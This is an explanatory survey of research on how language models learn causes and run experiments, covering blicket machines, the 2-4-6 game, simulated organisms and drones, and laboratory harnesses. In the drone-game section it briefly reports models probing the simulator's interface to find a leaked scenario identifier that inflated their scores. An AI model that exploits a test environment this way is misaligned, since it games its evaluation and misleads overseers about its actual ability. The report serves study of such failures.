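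### Text as a record of interventions

Text contains statements of causal facts and also records of what people did and what happened next. *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2023) argues that training text is therefore not purely observational. The data in a scientific paper come from an experiment even if the reader didn't run it, and so do the results in a programmer's account of changing one line of code at a time to find a bug.

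The two lamps on the box always come on together, either because a hidden coin toss controls both or because lamp X triggers lamp Y. Suppose a notebook records that someone ran X off a battery ten times and that Y came on every time. A reader who trusts the notebook can be about as sure as its writer that X triggers Y. The theorem does not rule this out, because it concerns data without interventions.

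But the writer must make it clear that they intervened. "Y was on all ten times that X was on" is true in both cases, so a reader with only that sentence could not choose between them. The notebook also contains no information about a different box. The theorem still applies to things that people have only observed, whether a model learns from the measurements or from a description of them.

Lampinen and colleagues' reply removes a general reason for thinking that a text-trained model cannot know about causes, by showing that text contains the information for many well-studied causes. It does not show that models learn this information. Text also contains false causal claims, as Zečević and colleagues stress, and training alone does not separate these from true ones.

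### How well models know real-world frequencies

Knowing what causes what is not enough to predict the size of an effect. In the invented drug example, 25 per cent of patients would survive if everyone took the drug, but calculating this requires knowing that about 24 per cent have high blood pressure. A model that had the right causal diagram but assumed that 50 per cent have high blood pressure would calculate a survival rate of about 51 per cent (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.016). Plečko and colleagues conclude that if a model's frequencies differ from the real ones, its answers about interventions are not guaranteed to be right.

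They therefore tested how well models know such frequencies, using 169 tasks based on ten sources of data about the US population. One task is about how many people of a given age have ever used marijuana. In some tests they compared the probabilities the model gave to "yes" and "no", and in others they had it choose a range, such as 20 to 25 per cent. A perfect answer scores 100 and an uninformed guess scores zero. If the true figure is 30 per cent, for example, a model that answers 40 per cent scores 50, because its error is half that of guessing 50 per cent.

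When the researchers used the probabilities of "yes" and "no", the best average score was 22 on questions about one characteristic, such as age, and 17 on questions that combined several. Having the models choose a range raised these to 41 and 33. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and o4-mini did better than the others on a selection of the harder questions. But giving every group the population average would score 46, and by that standard none of the models showed much knowledge of how groups differ. Web access did not help GPT-4.1 on 11 tasks where it had scored zero.

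This gap matters for a closed model that tries to calculate an effect from population statistics. It matters less for one that has read the result of a trial, because the trial measured the effect directly. Some errors also cancel out. A model that overestimates survival by ten percentage points both with and without a drug still gets the drug's effect right. The benchmark covers only the United States and models up to 2025, so it does not show how well the leading models of 2026 would do.

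### When observations and interventions disagree

If text can report interventions, a model might get better at causal questions when more of its training examples involve interventions. Xun (2026) tested this in *Evidence-Type Competition* by training small models from scratch on invented worlds made of numbers. The main models had about 26 million weights.

In each test world, X raises Y, but a hidden common cause raises X and lowers Y. The hidden cause has the stronger influence on the records, so Y tends to be low when X is high. In one world, the correlation between X and Y was −0.86, but raising X by 1 raised Y by about 0.53. A helpful drug can look harmful in the same way if the sickest patients get the largest doses.

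Xun increased the share of interventional examples in training from 0 to 100 per cent. Each trained model then received four observations from a new world and had to predict Y after someone set X to various values. These are the shares of worlds in which it got the direction of the effect right:

| Interventional share of training | 0% | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
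| Right direction | 50% | 30% | 20% | 40% | 40% | 40% |

There is no steady gain, and Xun attributes the 50 per cent at the start to luck. With more interventional training, the models predicted larger effects but still took their direction from the correlation in the prompt. This is not very surprising, because four observations from a new world don't determine the direction when there may be a hidden common cause. Most pairs of quantities in training had no such cause, so the correlation usually gave the right direction.

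The records in the prompt made much more difference. Xun trained three models entirely on questions about interventions but gave each a different kind of record, both in training and in the test. The results for 50 worlds were:

| Records in the prompt | Right direction | Almost no effect | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations only | 7 | 14 | 29 |
| Observations and interventions on X | 18 | 13 | 19 |
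| Interventions on X only | 41 | 5 | 4 |

The second model often followed the observations even when it had interventional records it could have used. Doubling the number of interventions in its prompt did not help. When Xun deleted the observations, the model got the direction right in seven of nine worlds, so training had taught it to use interventions, but observations in the prompt interfered.

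The 41 correct answers should be treated with some caution, because X raised Y in all the worlds used for training and testing. A model that always predicted a rise would have done well without using the records. On separate problems where some effects were negative, the second and third models did predict a rise nearly every time. Xun then retrained both on worlds with effects in either direction. When tested on such worlds, the model given only interventions recovered about three quarters of the true effect, which it could not have done without using the records. The model that was also given observations predicted almost no effect.

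In a larger version with 0.93 billion weights, adding observations still led to more reversed answers, in 14 of 44 worlds with observations and 3 of 50 without them. But this model was also worse at using interventions alone, and got only 14 of 50 worlds right. These models are all tiny by present standards and learned from synthetic numbers, so a leading language model might not make the same mistake. It is still worth checking for in a connected model, because its context window may contain both the results of its own experiments and readings it only observed.

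### Learning a method by imitation

Lampinen and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, asked whether someone could learn to be a scientist by reading about past experiments and then run successful new ones. Their formal argument starts with a system of *n* quantities linked by causes that form no loops. A learner studies records of an expert who works on many such systems. In each one, the expert first sets every quantity in turn to see what changes, then uses the results to reach some goal:

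do(*X*₁ = *x*₁), do(*X*₂ = *x*₂), …, do(*X*ₙ = *x*ₙ), then the best actions for the goal.

The first part is the same for every system, so the learner can copy it without knowing anything about the system in front of it. Doing so gives the learner the information it needs to work out what affects what. To choose the best action, it then has to draw the right conclusion from those results, which it can in principle learn to do from examples.

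With the lamp box, the learner would power each lamp in turn, several times, and watch the other. It could do this without having read about that box.

The method gets harder when causes work only in combination, as with two chemicals that react only when both are present. The expert must then vary pairs as well, which for ten quantities adds 45 pairs to the ten single interventions. The argument also shows only that a learner could acquire the method from records. Experiments are needed to find out whether training produces such a learner.

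### A causal link that never appeared in training

The first experiment had five quantities, A to E. Every round had a new causal diagram with new strengths for its links, plus some random variation. An agent had five steps to set quantities to −4 or 4 and see the results. It then had to make one of the quantities as large as possible.

The agent was a small neural network, not a language model. It learned only by imitating the recorded actions of an expert that always explored all five quantities and then chose the best action. The agent itself took no actions until the test. Training raised the probability of the expert's next action, much as a language model's training raises the probability of the next token.

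The training records covered 1,277 different diagrams, and D did not affect E in any of them, even indirectly. The two could still vary together because of a common cause. In the test, D was the strongest influence on E. An agent that had only learned which quantities usually affect E would have ignored D. To succeed, the agent had to set D, notice that E changed, and use D when the goal was to increase E. It also could not simply treat D like any other quantity, because each quantity had its own place in the agent's input and its own actions.

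The agent came close to the best possible score. Simpler rules, such as repeating whichever action had been followed by the highest value of E, could also have earned some reward. Lampinen and colleagues compared the agent's choices with this rule, another based on the largest change, and two based on correlations. The agent's choices matched the best strategy more closely than they matched any of these four rules.

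The agents' success depended on varied training. Agents trained on 428 diagrams instead of 1,277 did worse on the new link, and those trained on 195 did badly. Agents trained on systems with straight-line effects still got more than 75 per cent of the best possible score on systems with curved ones.

Intervening on everything is impractical in a real laboratory, so a second experiment tested whether agents could learn to choose which quantities to vary. There were ten quantities, but only five mattered in any round, and the expert varied only those. The agents learned to do the same, even for combinations of quantities that never appeared together in training. However, the agents were given a signal identifying the five that mattered. The scientists who tried to copy a new laser from written instructions had no such signal, and the hard part was finding out that the length of its connecting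 wire mattered.

### Explanations and Chinchilla

Written explanations can show why an action worked even when records of actions do not. Lampinen and colleagues trained agents to pick one object from a group shown in images. The right object always differed from the others in colour, shape and texture, so the agents could not tell from the rewards which property mattered. Some agents also had to predict explanations that mentioned only shape. Later, when a different object stood out in each property, those agents chose the one with the unusual shape. Agents trained on explanations about texture chose the one with the unusual texture.

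This is another reason the theorem does not settle what a reader can learn. The rewards fitted several hypotheses equally well, and the explanations led the agents to one of them. But the agents followed whichever explanation they got, so a learner of this kind can be no more accurate than the people who explain things to it.

The researchers also tested Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion weights that DeepMind had trained only to predict text, with no fine-tuning. They turned the picking game into words. In each of three trials, Chinchilla read a description of three identical objects, picked one, and chose to change its colour, shape or texture. It was then told whether picking the changed object earned a reward. In a final trial, it had to choose among three objects, one with an unusual colour, one with an unusual shape and one with an unusual texture. Acting and getting results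 back made Chinchilla a connected model, though only in a small simulated world.

The prompt contained four complete games played by an expert. In all of them, the rewarded property was one of two, such as colour or shape, and the test used a third property. Chinchilla could find and use the new property if the worked examples contained explanations such as "The rewarding dimension must not be color" and step-by-step reasoning. Without either, it failed to generalise to the new property, although it had some success with the other two properties. It also did far better than chance when the final trial unexpectedly had a fourth object.

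But Chinchilla had a lot of help. The researchers tried ten sets of worked examples for each version and used the one that gave the best results on the two familiar properties. The expert in the examples always tested colour, then shape, then texture. Chinchilla's performance fell drastically when texture was the new property and the expert stopped experimenting once it had found the answer. Texture came last in the expert's order, so the expert never tested it in those examples.

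The experiment shows that a model trained only on text can use a written demonstration of an experimental method to find something the demonstration did not contain. It does not show that Chinchilla had learned to experiment from its training text alone, because the prompt demonstrated the procedure four times.

### What the method still needs

To test whether experiments were necessary, Lampinen and colleagues trained and tested some of the five-quantity agents without interventions, letting them only watch the quantities vary. These agents did better than agents that went straight to the goal with no information, but much worse than agents that could intervene. Studying many other systems did not make up for being unable to intervene on the new one.

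A model can learn the method from text because the same steps work on many systems, but it cannot learn whether D affects E in a new system by reading about other systems. A closed model that has learned the method can tell a user to power each lamp in turn, but it cannot say which others will light up in response. A connected model could find out by powering the lamps itself, but even if developers retrained it on the results, it would have to experiment again on a box with different wiring.

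Other studies have mixed results on how reliably a learner acquires the method. Lampinen and colleagues mention earlier work by Eliza Kosoy and others in which agents trained by imitation did poorly on a causal learning task. Xun describes a later study by Aniket Vashishtha and others, who trained models on written demonstrations of causal rules and found that the models could apply the rules to more complex diagrams. In Xun's own results, the models did best when they had interventional records from the new world, which also fits the need for interventions. But Xun notes that Lampinen and colleagues did not test agents on conflicting observations and interventions.

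Lampinen and colleagues expect agents that also train on their own actions to develop more robust strategies than agents that only watch. The causal systems they studied were small and had no loops, whereas in many real systems effects influence their own causes, as when a heater warms a room and the thermostat then turns the heater off. The agents could also choose from only a few experiments, which were fixed in advance.

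Imitation has a further problem when the expert knows something that the records leave out. Lampinen and colleagues cite theoretical work by Pedro Ortega and others showing that demonstrations alone are then not sufficient in general. Suppose a chemist throws away a flask because it smells wrong, but records only that she threw it away. A model trained on her notebook may learn that chemists sometimes discard flasks, but not which ones. If she also wrote that a contaminant caused the smell, the model could learn to test for the contaminant, though it would need a sensor to detect it.

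## How well language models choose experiments and learn from results

Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Imitation versus Innovation*, argue that language models are best thought of as a cultural technology, like writing, print or libraries, that passes on what people have already found out. Children learn from others too, but they also discover things by acting on the world and seeing what happens. People can pass on a belief faithfully whether or not it is true, whereas a child who is wrong about how a toy works will soon see it do something unexpected. On this view, a text-trained model should do badly with a machine that nobody has written about.

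In one study, children, adults and language models answered questions about choosing tools, such as whether to use a coffee lid, a plant pot or a succulent to hold a hot cup of coffee without a cardboard sleeve. Children aged three to seven chose the useful object 85 per cent of the time and adults 96 per cent. Models of the time, including GPT-3.5 and Claude, were almost as good as people at matching objects that go together, but they tended to choose the lid for the coffee. This suggests that they relied on which words occur together. The study did not test discovery through exploration, because nobody tried out the objects.

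### The blicket machine

A better test uses a machine that lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are on it. Alison Gopnik and David Sobel introduced it in 2000 to study how children learn about causes. They invented the word so that nobody could rely on what others had told them about blickets. Some machines light up with any one blicket, while others light up only when all the blickets are on them. Four-year-olds who played freely with an on-screen version worked out which objects were blickets and used them to turn on the machine.

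Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik report that models including OpenAI's GPT and Google's PaLM struggled with the same problem. The researchers described the children's tests to the models in words and asked questions such as whether the red block was a blicket. The failures show that the models had trouble learning from results, but they don't show how well the models would have chosen tests themselves.

In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) let adults and connected models choose their own tests on a simulated machine with four objects. They called the active objects "nexioms" instead of the usual "blickets" in case participants already knew the task. Models are even more likely to know it. *REASONING GYM* (2025), a collection of tasks for training models, includes blicket puzzles, so high scores on the usual version may partly reflect practice.

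A hypothesis about the four-object machine specifies which objects are nexioms and whether any one is enough or all are needed. There are 16 possible sets of nexioms, including the empty set, and two possible rules, which makes 32 hypotheses. If *N* of them fit the results before a test and *N*′ still fit afterwards, the test's information gain is log₂(*N*/*N*′) bits.

Suppose A and B are the nexioms and both are needed. A lucky experimenter could find this out in three tests:

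| Objects on the machine | Result | Hypotheses left | Information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | On | 15 | 1.09 bits |
| A | Off | 6 | 1.32 bits |
| B | Off | 1 | 2.58 bits |

After the first test, 15 hypotheses remain. In 12 of them, any one nexiom is enough to turn the machine on, and at least one of A and B is a nexiom. In the other 3, all the nexioms are needed, and the only nexioms are A, B or both. This count assumes that a machine with no nexioms never comes on. The gains add up to 5 bits, or log₂ 32.

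The experimenter was lucky to start with the right pair out of six. With A alone, the machine would have stayed off, leaving 23 of the 32 hypotheses, a gain of only 0.48 bits. Averaged over all 32 hypotheses, a first test gains 0.86 bits with one object and almost exactly 1 bit with two, the most a yes-or-no result can give on average. Testing all four objects together gains about 0.34 bits, because the machine would come on under 30 of the 32 hypotheses.

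The example also shows why "all needed" rules are harder to find. If any one nexiom is enough, seeing the machine come on for A alone proves that A is a nexiom. When both are needed, testing objects one at a time never turns the machine on, and seeing it come on for the right pair doesn't by itself show that both were needed.

### Adults and six models

Earlier studies found that adults who only watch someone else's tests often miss "all needed" rules, although preschool children infer them readily. Samiei and colleagues split 306 adults into three groups of 102, with half of each group facing each rule. Explorers chose their own tests. Each observer watched one explorer's tests and results. Proposers also chose tests, but saw the results of an explorer's tests instead of their own.

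When all the nexioms were needed, 69 per cent of explorers identified them exactly, compared with 45 per cent of observers and 12 per cent of proposers. Explorers and observers saw the same evidence, so the explorers' advantage came from having chosen it. Someone who puts A and B on the machine is usually testing a hypothesis, but an observer may be wondering about C. The proposers' low score is harder to interpret. They saw how the light responded to someone else's objects, which is misleading evidence about their own, so they may just have been confused.

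Six models from 2025 also explored the machine, with 24 trials for each rule. This is how often they got both the nexioms and the rule right:

| Model | All needed | Any suffices | Accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 22 | 24 | Text and images |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 | 23 | Text and images |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 | 19 | Text and images |
| deepseek-reasoner | 8 | 24 | Text only |
| o4-mini | 6 | 18 | Text and images |
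| deepseek-chat | 1 | 11 | Text only |

All six models received the task as text. The text-only deepseek-reasoner did better on both rules than o4-mini, which can take images, so that ability does not explain the scores.

Among the adults who explored, 67 per cent solved the "all needed" machine and 94 per cent solved the other machine. GPT-5 did better, solving them 92 and 100 per cent of the time. When it solved an "all needed" machine, it used an average of 10.4 tests, while successful adults used 11.2. Samiei and colleagues emphasise that even strong models generally remained below the top human performers, who needed only 8.5 tests. But they defined top performers as people with perfect scores, so no model could have been more accurate.

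The model results are less certain than 24 independent trials would make them. Two of the four objects were nexioms, which allows only six combinations. Each model was tested on each combination four times with the randomness in its output set to zero, so the repeated trials may have gone almost the same way.

GPT-5's score still counts against the idea that language models can only pass on what others have found, because nobody had written down which objects were nexioms in a given trial. Gopnik could reply that the newer reasoning models do not learn by imitation alone. Their developers also have them attempt problems and reward correct answers, which is closer to a child's trial and error. This reply would preserve her distinction between passing on knowledge and discovering it, but the distinction would no longer separate children from language models.

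### Expecting the wrong kind of rule

In 2025, Anthony GX-Chen and others found that language models reliably inferred rules in which any one cause is enough to produce an effect, but failed to infer rules in which all the causes are needed together. In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026), Alderete, Benthall and colleagues describe this as a bias that models inherit from text written by adults, who also have it.

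Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved every standard version of a simulated blicket machine when it was told in advance that either of two rules was possible. Samiei and colleagues told their participants the two rules only after the exploration. The difficulty may therefore be thinking of an "all needed" rule rather than testing for one, but the studies used different models, so this comparison is not conclusive.

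Alderete and colleagues then made the machine harder by changing its rule without warning. At first it needed A and B together. Once the model had turned it on a set number of times, it needed C, D and E instead. They compared three set-ups:

- In the plain version, the model had only a description of the task.
- In the staged version, instructions led it through testing single objects, testing combinations, evaluating the evidence and verifying the conclusion.
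- In the monitored version, a smaller model also looked for signs that an established rule had stopped working. If it found any, the system sent a message that the rule appeared to have changed, with instructions for investigating.

These are the results of 50 attempts with each version:

| | Plain | Staged | Monitored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered right after the change, with the old rule | 7 | 14 | 3 |
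| Kept exploring and found the new rule | 22 of 30 | 31 of 33 | 41 of 43 |
| Correct overall | 35 | 34 | 45 |

The remaining attempts ended before the rule changed, so the old rule was still correct. The stages made the model better at finding the new rule but also more likely to trigger the change and then stop. These two effects cancelled out until the researchers added the monitor.

Much of this gain depended on the designers having anticipated that a rule might stop working, because the monitor's message included the most surprising fact the model had to discover. The added structure gave no reliable benefit on a machine where the order of the objects mattered, and it did not help when the right pair worked only 70 per cent of the time. In that case the monitor often detected that results were unreliable, but accuracy stayed between 73 and 77 per cent in all three versions. Repeating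 tests would have helped, since the right pair would fail three times in a row only 2.7 per cent of the time. The study, by the company Amigo AI, tested only one family of models.

### Confirmation bias in a game made of text

A language model that can run code doesn't need a sensor to learn about numbers or computer programs. When it changes a line of code and runs the program, the output is already text. If it experiments poorly in this setting, the cause can't be a lack of senses.

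*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested models on a number game that psychologist Peter Wason used in 1960. Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2-4-6 fitted a hidden rule, which they had to discover by proposing other sets of three. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order. Someone who guesses "each number is two more than the last" might try 8-10-12, but the answer would be "yes" under either rule. Trying 1-2-3 is more useful because a "yes" proves the guess wrong.

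Confirmation bias is the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. Wason measured it by dividing the number of tests that contradicted a person's current guess by the number that fitted it. The ratio averaged 1.79 for the six people whose first announced rule was correct and 0.24 for the rest.

Jhaveri and colleagues gave models up to 45 turns to find each of a range of hidden rules. They tested eight models, three of them both with and without step-by-step reasoning. All except GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro accept only text. Success ranged from 6 per cent for the smallest model without reasoning to 73 per cent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. In every case, the models ran more tests that fitted their guess than tests that contradicted it.

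The researchers then tried two remedies that psychologists had developed for people. One prompt told the model to take a property of its last test and try the opposite, such as decreasing numbers after increasing ones. The other had it look for two rules at once, one for the sets that fitted and one for those that did not. These are the average success rates:

| | Usual prompt | Opposites | Two rules |
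|---|---|---|---|
| With step-by-step reasoning | 42% | 55% | 57% |
| Without it | 19% | 25% | 13% |

The gains came from changing the prompt, which is an intervention, so they are better evidence that the choice of tests matters than a correlation between bias and failure would be. But the prompts also changed other things. For example, the smallest reasoning model wrote over 50 per cent more per turn when told to try opposites.

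A test that fits the current guess can still refute it. If the guess is "increasing numbers" and the hidden rule is "increasing even numbers", 1-3-5 fits the guess, but the answer "no" shows that the guess is wrong. A bias toward tests that fit the guess also cannot fully explain failure, because step-by-step reasoning raised Qwen3-32B's success rate from 33 to 41 per cent even though its ratio of contradicting to fitting tests fell from 0.50 to 0.14.

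### Simulated drones and genes

Real experiments are rarely as clear as a number game. In *CausalGame*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 30 models design drones for a simulated mission by dividing protection among seven parts, such as the engine and the antenna. Each model could fly 200 test drones in up to ten batches before submitting a final design.

In one scenario, a working antenna reveals a drone's position to the enemy, so many of the drones that return have damaged antennas. Strengthening the antenna gets more drones shot down, but it looks sensible because the model can inspect only the drones that return. This is selection bias, in which the way cases enter the data creates a misleading pattern. A model can avoid being misled by varying the protection and comparing how many drones return.

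The best model, Claude Opus 4.5, reached a survival rate of 68 per cent, while the best possible designs would reach 78 to 85 per cent, depending on the scenario. The model's written explanation earned any credit for causal reasoning in only 5 to 7 per cent of sessions, so the successful designs seem to have come mostly from trial and error.

Some models instead probed the simulator's software interface and found an identifier that revealed which hidden scenario was running. Survival in those trials was 18.5 percentage points higher on average, until the researchers closed the leak. Using only text, the models had discovered something they hadn't been told, but it was about the program rather than what makes drones survive.

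Gogleva, Charman and colleagues (2026), in *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause*, tested whether models understand the systems they fix. The models included Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, both from 2026. Each simulated organism had 20 genes that influenced one another, three external signals, three measurable traits and one faulty component, such as a gene stuck at high activity. The model could run up to 31 experiments, raising, lowering or blocking genes or switching on signals. It then had to name the fault, and then propose a change that would restore the healthy traits.

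On 20 organisms of medium difficulty, both Claude models restored the traits every time, but Opus named the right fault in only 55 per cent of cases and Sonnet in 35 per cent. DeepSeek V3, which accepts only text, restored the traits in 90 per cent of cases and named the right fault in 20 per cent. A change later in the causal chain can compensate for a fault without correcting it, much as Stahl could transform substances despite being wrong about phlogiston.

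A lack of experiments did not explain the wrong diagnoses. A model's longer sessions were no more successful than its shorter ones, and the available experiments could identify the fault for 53 of the 60 organisms in the full study. Where the true fault and another fault could both have produced the initial traits, the models ran at least one experiment that distinguished the two in 91 per cent of sessions. They still named the right fault in only 30 per cent of those sessions.

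To find out what went wrong, Gogleva and colleagues gave the models records of real sessions and two candidate faults. When the records also included the predicted result of every experiment under each fault, the models chose the correct fault 88 to 100 per cent of the time. Without these predictions, they did so 51 to 74 per cent of the time, where chance was 50 per cent. The models could find the decisive result and interpret it, but they had trouble working out what each fault would cause.

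SciPredict found that models were also weak at predicting the results of published experiments. This weakness affects their choice of experiments too, because a test can only separate two hypotheses if they imply different results. Of the experiments the models chose for the organisms, 24.1 per cent distinguished the true fault from a rival, compared with 19.2 per cent of experiments picked at random. The four-object machine's behaviour is much easier to predict, which may be why GPT-5 did so well on it.

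The models also treated noise as evidence. When the readings expected from two faults differed by less than the measurement error, the models identified the result as inconclusive in only 30 to 53 per cent of cases. Otherwise, they usually chose the fault whose expected reading was closer to the result.

Models named the fault correctly in 71 per cent of sessions in which they pushed the faulty component both up and down, compared with 4 per cent of sessions in which they pushed it in only one direction. Testing both ways may not have caused the success, since a model that already suspects the right component may test it more thoroughly. Requiring models to test every suspect in both directions could show whether doing so helps. The researchers ran each model only once per organism, and they do not claim that the same failure rates would occur in real biology.

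### Where the results end up

In these tests, the results were in the model's context window while it worked. A typical record of 22 experiments on the simulated organisms took up only 1,000 to 1,500 tokens, so space was not the problem. In one session, the model tested gene G008 in three ways, and each result was evidence against G008 being the fault, but 14 experiments later the model named G008 as the fault.

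In the blicket study where the rule changed, nothing carried over between sessions, so a model that had just encountered a rule change was no more likely to expect one in the next session.

Saved notes can prevent this loss. *CauProphet* (2026), for example, describes an agent that stores useful reasoning from an investigation as an "experience" and searches its stored knowledge later. People can read and correct such notes, which they can't easily do with weights. But if a note records only the mistaken conclusion "G008 was the fault", later sessions will start from that mistake. Saving the readings as well would make it possible to check the conclusion.

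To build the benefit of the "opposites" prompt into the weights, Jhaveri and colleagues had Qwen3 models play the number game with that prompt, then trained them on the tests the models had chosen. The retrained models did about as well on new rules without the prompt as they had with it, so they had learned a way of choosing tests rather than the answers to particular games. They also improved on the blicket machine, though less than they had with the prompt. When allowed to retry mathematics problems after a wrong answer, the smaller model solved 60 per cent of one set, up from 33 per cent. The larger model's gains in mathematics were not statistically significant.

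### Training a model to choose interventions

In that study, the retrained models learned by copying examples of good tests. Cooper and Velasquez (2026), in *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)*, instead trained a small text-only model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, on how useful its own interventions were. The model read a description of a simulated system, including which quantities directly affect which, and proposed four interventions, such as do(*X*₂ = 1.3). The simulator ran each one, and a copy of a separate predictor learned from the results. Usefulness depended mainly on how much the predictor's error fell, with a small bonus for variety. Training then raised the probability of the most useful proposal relative to the least useful.

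Cooper and Velasquez used rankings because the benefit of an experiment shrinks as knowledge grows. They write the reward for intervention *a* at time *t* as

*r*ₜ(*a*) = *f*(*t*) × *g*(*a*)

where *f*(*t*) is a positive number that falls over time and *g*(*a*) is how good the intervention is compared with others. In their tests, the typical reward fell about 500-fold. A fall like this makes the size of the reward a poor guide, but if *g* stays the same, the better of two interventions is still the better one.

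With five quantities, ACE reduced the predictor's total error to a median of 0.61, compared with 1.99 for a standard method that picks the experiment with the highest expected information gain and 2.21 for random choice. One quantity had two direct causes, and ACE made 99.8 per cent of its interventions on those two causes without being told to. With 30 quantities, its lowest error during training averaged 1.95, compared with about 5.8 for three simple methods. But by the end of training its average error had risen to 4.13, with large differences between the three runs.

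The comparison counts only the intervention that ACE selected at each step, although the simulator ran all four proposals during training. These extra runs alone do not explain the gain, because the same procedure with random proposals reached only 2.10 on the five-quantity system. A laboratory, however, would have to pay for all four. ACE also started with the causal diagram, which experimenters often want to find out. The separate predictor stored how strongly one quantity affects another, and the language model's weights stored only which interventions were worth making.

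### The case for learning from experience

The computer scientists David Silver and Richard Sutton make a broader case for this kind of training in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that a system trained to imitate people cannot get far beyond what people know, so future systems should learn mainly from the results of their own actions. For example, a model trained on the thought of 300 years ago might have reasoned in terms of Newton's mechanics, which people moved beyond by forming hypotheses and running experiments. Silver and Sutton share Gopnik's view of imitation, but they conclude that developers should build systems that explore.

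Rewarding good outcomes may not lead to understanding. In the simulated organisms, a model that restored the traits after a wrong diagnosis did as well at that task as one that understood the fault, so training on restored traits would reinforce both. In the drone game, training on survival would have rewarded models for finding the leaked identifier. ACE avoids part of this problem by rewarding better predictions, which are harder to make without learning how the system works.

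Experience is also slow to collect outside a computer. Jhaveri and colleagues used 72,000 turns of the number game for training. If each turn had been an hour-long chemical test, running them all on one piece of equipment would have taken more than eight years. Simulations are much faster and can reveal consequences that nobody had worked out, but they can't reveal a cause that the programmers didn't include.

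## From a written command to a laboratory experiment and back

To find a cause that no programmer has put into a simulation, a model needs real materials and equipment, and software that turns its text into heat or movement.

### One cycle

Suppose a connected model has to find out whether warmth helps a white powder dissolve. It writes this command:

`{"device": "heater_1", "action": "set_temperature", "celsius": 40}`

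The format is JSON, which stores data as labelled text. A program called a harness picks the command out of the model's reply and checks it. If there is no heater_1, or if the command sets the temperature to 400 degrees, the harness sends back an error message instead of running the command. Otherwise, it passes the command to the heater's driver, a program that turns commands into signals the heater responds to. Some minutes later, a sensor measures the light passing through the beaker. The harness adds "light transmitted: 78 per cent" to the model's context window, and the model writes its next command.

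If the detector is a camera, the harness returns an image, or a text description if the model can't take images. The model receives only what the detector recorded and the harness passed on, so it could not tell from a result of "78 per cent" that half the water had evaporated.

*Evaluating LLM-based AI agents integrated with materials synthesis tools* (Yanguas-Gil, 2026) describes this loop as a common way to connect language models to equipment. Designers differ in how much they let the model write. One system for an atomic force microscope, which probes a surface with a very fine tip, runs whatever Python code the model produces. Another, for a machine that grows thin films, accepts only JSON that calls a few functions. Letting the model write any code allows long sequences of steps that nobody planned for, but a short list of functions is easier to check.

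### From Coscientist to the Model Hardware Standard

Coscientist, which Boiko, MacKnight and colleagues described in *Nature* in 2023, was one of the earliest systems in which a language model designed and ran chemical experiments. Its model, GPT-4, could write four commands. GOOGLE searched the web, PYTHON ran code, DOCUMENTATION looked up technical instructions and EXPERIMENT sent a procedure to the laboratory. Software without a language model interpreted and carried out the procedure, and GPT-4 received the results before writing its next command.

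A command can be valid and still ask for the wrong experiment. Yanguas-Gil describes a test with a machine for atomic layer deposition, which builds up a film by exposing a surface to two chemicals in turn. Models received a list of the chemicals in the machine's supply channels. A request for ten cycles of "TMA/water" names both chemicals, so the model only has to find their channels. A request for ten cycles of alumina names only the product, so the model must also know what alumina is made from. These are some of the average scores, where 1 is perfect:

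| Model | Chemicals named | Only the product named |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 (text only) | 0.80 | 0.39 |
| GPT-4o (takes images) | 1.00 | 0.72 |
| o3 (takes images) | 1.00 | 0.96 |

Models tended to do worse on processes that few papers cover. The researchers scored the commands without running the machine, so the test measured what the models had learned beforehand, not what they could learn from results.

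Connecting a model to several devices takes work, because each tends to have its own programming interface. In August 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced the Model Hardware Standard, which began as a collaboration with the Janelia Research Campus. It gives every device a driver that accepts the same simple commands. "Read" commands get information, such as a temperature, and "write" commands change something, such as the temperature setting.

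The driver also produces a reference file listing what the device can measure, what the model can adjust and what safety limits apply. Users add plain-language notes on facts missing from the device's code, such as the weight of a robot arm. People have often kept such facts in paper manuals or in their heads, so the file puts some tacit knowledge into text.

In one test, Claude adjusted a laser, checked a camera image to see where the beam had moved, and repeated this until it understood the effect of its adjustments. It then wrote a script that aligns the laser with a single command and no further reasoning from the model. Claude was trained on images as well as text, but a text-only model could have followed the same procedure if software had converted each image into the beam's position as text.

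This resembles how people learn to use a microscope by turning its knobs and watching. But the beam was visible, and people already knew how to align a laser. Claude learned how this particular laser responded, which no general textbook could have covered.

Anthropic also reports pilot projects by its partners. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University ran dose-response experiments about three times as fast as before, using an agent to control equipment through three computers with incompatible interfaces. At the University of Washington, an agent watched the curves from a machine that copies DNA and stopped it at the right moment. QuEra, which builds quantum computers, had an agent develop a controller that returns a laser to the exact frequency required. The controller succeeds 99.3 per cent of the time without human help.

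These short accounts come from a company promoting its standard and from the partners who tried it. They give good reason to think that models can operate varied equipment, but they include little information about how often the agents failed. The 99.3 per cent success rate is for the finished controller, not the agent's experiments.

### GPT-5 looks for a cheaper protein

In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, a much more detailed study by OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, Smith, Wong and colleagues had GPT-5 look for cheaper ways to make a protein without living cells. Ginkgo is a biotechnology company with an automated laboratory in Boston. The protein is made in a mixture of lysate (the contents of broken-up bacteria), DNA with the instructions for the protein, and cheaper ingredients such as salts, sugars, and buffers that keep the acidity steady.

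GPT-5 takes images as well as text, but it was connected to the laboratory through text. It wrote each design as a JSON file for a plastic plate with 384 small wells. A plate tested 78 recipes in four wells each, and the remaining wells held controls and samples of known concentration. Software checked that the ingredients were available, the volumes were allowed and the layout was correct. Some designs failed, so the researchers had GPT-5 produce twice as many as they needed.

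Machines then filled the wells and usually kept them at 30 degrees for 20 hours. The protein glows green, so a plate reader could measure each well's brightness. Software used the known samples to convert brightness into grams of protein per litre. GPT-5 received these yields in another JSON file and designed the next round. Smith and colleagues do not report retraining GPT-5 on the results, so it was a connected model.

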